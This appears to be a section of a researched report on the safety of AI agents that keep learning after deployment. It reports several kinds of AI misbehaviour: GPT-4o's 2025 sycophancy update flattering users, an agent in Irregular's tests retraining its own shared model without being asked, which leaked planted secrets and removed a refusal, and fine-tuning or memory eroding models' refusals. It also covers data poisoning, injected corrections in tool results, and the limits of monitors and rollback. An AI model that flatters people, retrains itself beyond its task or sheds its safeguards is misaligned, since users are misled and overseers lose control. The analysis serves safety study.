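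False alarms make the operator's job harder. If the tests wrongly reject 1 per cent of the good updates, they stop 9,990 good ones each night along with 990 harmful ones. No team could review nearly 11,000 rejected updates a day to find the harmful ones. The operator can discard them all, but then each affected agent loses a night's learning and nobody finds out what went wrong with the harmful updates.

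The calculation also assumes that updates fail independently, but separate models usually share a base model, a training program and a judge. A fault in any of these could spoil most of the million updates on the same night. The failure would then be as widespread as one caused by a bad central update, but with a million different models to repair instead of one.

### One bad update for everyone

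In practice, central updates go wrong much more often than the table suggests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the failure. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

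The tests before release gave few warnings. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed happy with it.

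The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing them. An agent that learns from its own user's approval has the same problem with each nightly update, so its operator needs at least one measure of quality that doesn't depend on that approval.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was a problem. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat faults in a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy.

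The episode lasted less than a week, largely because many people saw the same fault at once and OpenAI had a known good version ready. With separate models, people who enjoy flattery would have got more of it and the rest less, with no sudden change for everyone to complain about. But a company that had kept its own model out of the April update would not have been affected.

### Safeguards that wear away

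Catastrophic forgetting can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, just as it can make it lose the ability to write Java. A coding agent's daily work contains almost no dangerous requests, so nothing in its training data reinforces the refusals.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to about 32 per cent of their test requests, up from about 5 per cent. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from under 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. Mixing safety examples into the training data restored some of the lost safety.

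These models are old, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by some of the same researchers, suggests why the problem persists. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that begins with "Here is" instead of "I can't" will usually comply with a harmful request. Training an assistant to get straight to the point can change these tokens. The researchers proposed limiting how much fine-tuning can change them, which protected the models much better in their tests.

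*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in agents that improve themselves. It covers agents that change their weights, memory, tools or way of working, and calls harmful changes misevolution. Models trained on data they had generated tended to become less safe. One of the largest losses occurred without training, in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused about 99 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only about 54 per cent once it had a memory of its past work. Telling it to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the figure to about 67 per cent.

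An agent with frozen weights can still lose its safeguards, but it is easier to repair than one that fine-tunes itself, because an operator can empty its memory and get the old behaviour back the same day.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to a set of general questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Researchers at OpenAI later reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse this kind of damage.

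This result is relevant to agents that learn from code their users keep, because users often keep code with security holes they haven't noticed. But every example in the experiment was bad, and real sessions would mix good and bad code, so an agent's daily updates would probably have a much weaker effect.

Training during use can also strengthen safeguards, as it did in the CLaaS experiment. That experiment scored the model only on whether it kept to its rules, whereas the studies of lost refusals all trained on something else. To keep an agent's safeguards, an operator should therefore include examples of them in every update, just as replay preserves other old skills.

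### Agents that retrain their own model uninvited

In all the systems discussed so far, engineers decided that the model should learn. In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a report on agents that made that decision themselves.

The researchers used one open-weight model for two jobs. One copy ran an application that translated ordinary requests into an invented query language, and another ran a coding agent that maintained the application. The application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent fine-tuned the model, though it could have changed the software around it, and put the new version into service. Because both jobs used the same weights, the agent had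 also changed the model that would run future copies of itself.

Two further tests show the harm such a repair can cause. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the researchers planted six invented private values in material that ended up in the training data. The new model could reproduce three of them without access to the original source: a fake API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. In the other test, the model had learned to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, but it stopped refusing after the agent's repair. This change affected every service that used the shared model.

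The researchers had given the agent the weights, the training tools and permission to deploy, so this was not an escape. The refusal it removed was a business rule, not a safeguard against serious harm, and retraining was a reasonable way to do what it had been told. The agent was more likely to propose training when the tools were available, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application. More capable models suggested fine-tuning even without any hint in the task, although they often failed to complete the whole update.

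Companies that let agents train themselves would create the same conditions in which Irregular saw this. A fairly simple remedy, in principle, is to have a separate process test each update and decide whether to deploy it, though the agent may have good reasons to propose the update and even to run the training. Irregular recommends something similar and adds that the operator should state in advance whether changing the model is part of the task.

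### Poisoned lessons

An attacker can also target the training data. In a shared continual model, every user is a potential source of training examples, so someone with many accounts could reward the answers they want other people to receive. Even a million honest users might not drown out such an attack. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, almost regardless of how much clean data the models had seen. However, the researchers trained the models from scratch and only made them produce gibberish after a certain phrase, so the study doesn't show how easily someone could plant something worse through a few thousand ratings.

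With a separate model, strangers can't rate the agent's answers, but they can still write text that the agent reads. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues let the judge turn tool results, as well as user replies, into training hints, so a web page or an email could contain text that looks like a correction. Such text affects a frozen agent only until the session ends, unless the agent saves it in a note. If an agent trains on the text, the effect can last for months, and the user can't remove it by finding and deleting a line of text.

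One advantage of separate models is that such an attack harms only one user. However, an attacker who gets many agents to read the same page could poison them all, and each owner would have to discover the poisoning on their own.

Some privacy measures make poisoning harder to find. Gboard's secure aggregation, for example, prevents the server from checking any one phone's update for signs of an attack. But Gboard also limits how far any one phone can move the average, which both protects secrets and restricts attackers.

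### Private data in personal weights

Irregular's planted address shows that a model can repeat private details from its training data even when the training had another purpose. An agent that trains on its owner's email every night will have far more private details to repeat, and anyone who can question the model or copy its adapter may be able to extract some of them.

Keeping users' conversations separate on the server doesn't stop a model from leaking what it learned from them. In OpenClaw-RL, every request has a session identifier, so the server never mixes up two users' conversations. But in its main experiment, three simulated users trained the same weights, so something learned from one could in principle appear in an answer to another. Giving each user separate weights prevents this, but what the model learned could still leak if a thief copied the adapter, or if the agent revealed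 it to a colleague, customer or website while acting for its owner.

Data is difficult to remove once an agent has trained on it. If the agent trains on a confidential contract on 3 March and the owner asks for its removal in June, deleting the contract from the stored sessions leaves the weights unchanged. The only sure method is to go back to the version of 2 March and repeat three months of training without the contract. The operator must also delete every version saved since then. Keeping fewer saved versions therefore helps protect privacy but makes it harder to recover from a bad update.

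An agent can reduce the risk of leaking private information by keeping passwords, addresses and documents in notes and training only on how it does its work. A filter can remove obvious secrets before training, but it will miss others, such as a remark that lets a reader work out someone's illness.

### What tests before release can catch

Automatically testing a million agents would cost less than it sounds, about $8 per agent per year. A daily test of 1,000 requests, each with 1,000 tokens of question and answer, involves as many tokens as a day's training in the earlier cost example. It needs half as many operations per token, so it would cost half as much as the training.

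Such a test can catch a collapse like the one that replay settings caused in one of the CLaaS models, but it is much worse at detecting small losses. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests and an update lowers the true rate to 98 per cent. Chance can easily move the difference between two such tests by half a point, so an alarm set at a one-point fall would miss about half of these updates. It would also miss any hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase, unless the test contained that phrase.

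Comparing each night's model with the previous night's hides gradual losses. If the share of dangerous test requests that the model refuses falls by a tenth of a percentage point each night, no single comparison will show the decline, but after a year the share will be about 36 points lower. Operators should therefore compare every new version with the original, fully tested model.

The Oxford essay warns that constant testing may become training data, teaching the model to pass tests rather than behave well. An operator can prevent most of this by keeping test sessions out of training, as OpenClaw-RL already does with housekeeping requests. But the operator can't exclude outsiders' tests if it doesn't recognise them as tests.

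### Drift, limits and rollback

The Oxford essay proposes a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before it must be evaluated again. An obvious measure is KL divergence, which the aTTT researchers used to track their agents' drift. But a large divergence can mean only that the agent has learned its owner's style, and the average can miss a serious loss. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a model could stop refusing dangerous requests entirely and its average divergence over ordinary work would hardly change. The operator therefore has to measure drift on requests chosen to reveal such losses, which again tests only for known risks.

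Researchers might instead look inside the model for the mechanisms that produce refusals and check after each update that they still work. This would be quicker than trying thousands of requests and might give an earlier warning. According to the essay, the tools for this don't exist yet, because current methods describe a model at one moment and not how it changes.

It also suggests freezing the parts of a model that hold its safeguards while other parts learn. An adapter leaves the base model's weights fixed, but while it is on, it can cancel what the base model would have done. Making the adapter smaller doesn't help much. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in the hidden states, and even a rank-1 adapter can change one direction.

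Putting the fixed part outside the model that learns is safer. A separate filter model whose weights never change can check the agent's requests and answers, and the surrounding software can stop the agent from sending money or deleting files without permission. A million different agents can share one filter, so a developer can test it as thoroughly as a central model. A filter can recognise instructions for making a weapon, but it would probably have let GPT-4o's flattery through, because each flattering answer was harmless enough by itself.

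Resetting the weights after every task, as aTTT does, is the strictest limit, but it prevents any lasting learning. Rollback is a compromise, and for a personal adapter it only requires loading an earlier file, which takes seconds, whereas OpenAI needed a day to restore GPT-4o across its service. Knowing how far to go back is harder. An owner who notices in June that the agent has become careless may not know whether an update in May or one in February caused it, and going back to February would also erase four months of useful learning.

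A provider that hosts all the agents could find some of these faults by comparing the agents with each other. If 500 agents stop checking their work in the same week, they probably share a cause, and the provider can look for it. The provider would need to test or observe every customer's agent. Customers who train on their own machines, often to avoid that kind of observation, would have to find the fault themselves.

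### When the law treats a modifier as the provider

There is also the legal question of who is responsible for a model that its user has changed. The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible once another company has fine-tuned the model.

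The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to answer this. The Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As an indication, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original:

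C_modification > C_original / 3

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute trained the original model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

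The Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. The later year is probably a mistake, since the day and month are the same, but a company close to the limit should check whether the Commission has revised the document.

A single personal agent will never use a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Suppose that model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, 6 operations per weight per token, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. An agent that trains on a million tokens a day uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a year, so it would take about 20,000 years to reach a third. A company that trains a million such agents would reach it in eight days.

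The result therefore depends on which updates count together, and the guidelines have no explicit rule on this. They define training compute as the total that contributes to changes in a model's weights, so adding up a year of nightly updates to one agent seems natural. Adding up the updates of a million different agents seems much less natural, because none of those models has changed very much. But if the company merges them into one model, the training behind all the merged weights counts under the annex on estimating compute. A company like Cursor, which keeps training one descendant of another developer's model, has more reason to watch the running total than a company with many small adapters.

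When developers update their own models, the Commission applies a different rule and treats all later training, however extensive, as part of the same model's life. The developer must keep the documentation up to date. For a model with systemic risk, it must also assess the risk continuously, with more thorough checks at intervals and before important decisions. The Oxford essay's claim that current regulation assumes a clear line between development and deployment is therefore too broad, at least for these models. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the Commission decides case by case which of them is the modifier, and control over the weights is an important factor.

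The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, also cover learning after release. A provider can describe in advance how such a system will change, and changes within that description don't require a new assessment. This would suit an adapter with fixed limits better than an agent free to learn anything. But Mayer Brown reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed these rules, so they don't apply yet.

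The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safeguards weaken. The 2023 experiments removed many of a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used in its original training. Because the one-third limit is only an indication, the Commission could still argue that removing refusals this way significantly altered the model's systemic risk. The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original developer can't foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to expect when a million agents are learning from a million people's work.

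Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers where those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.
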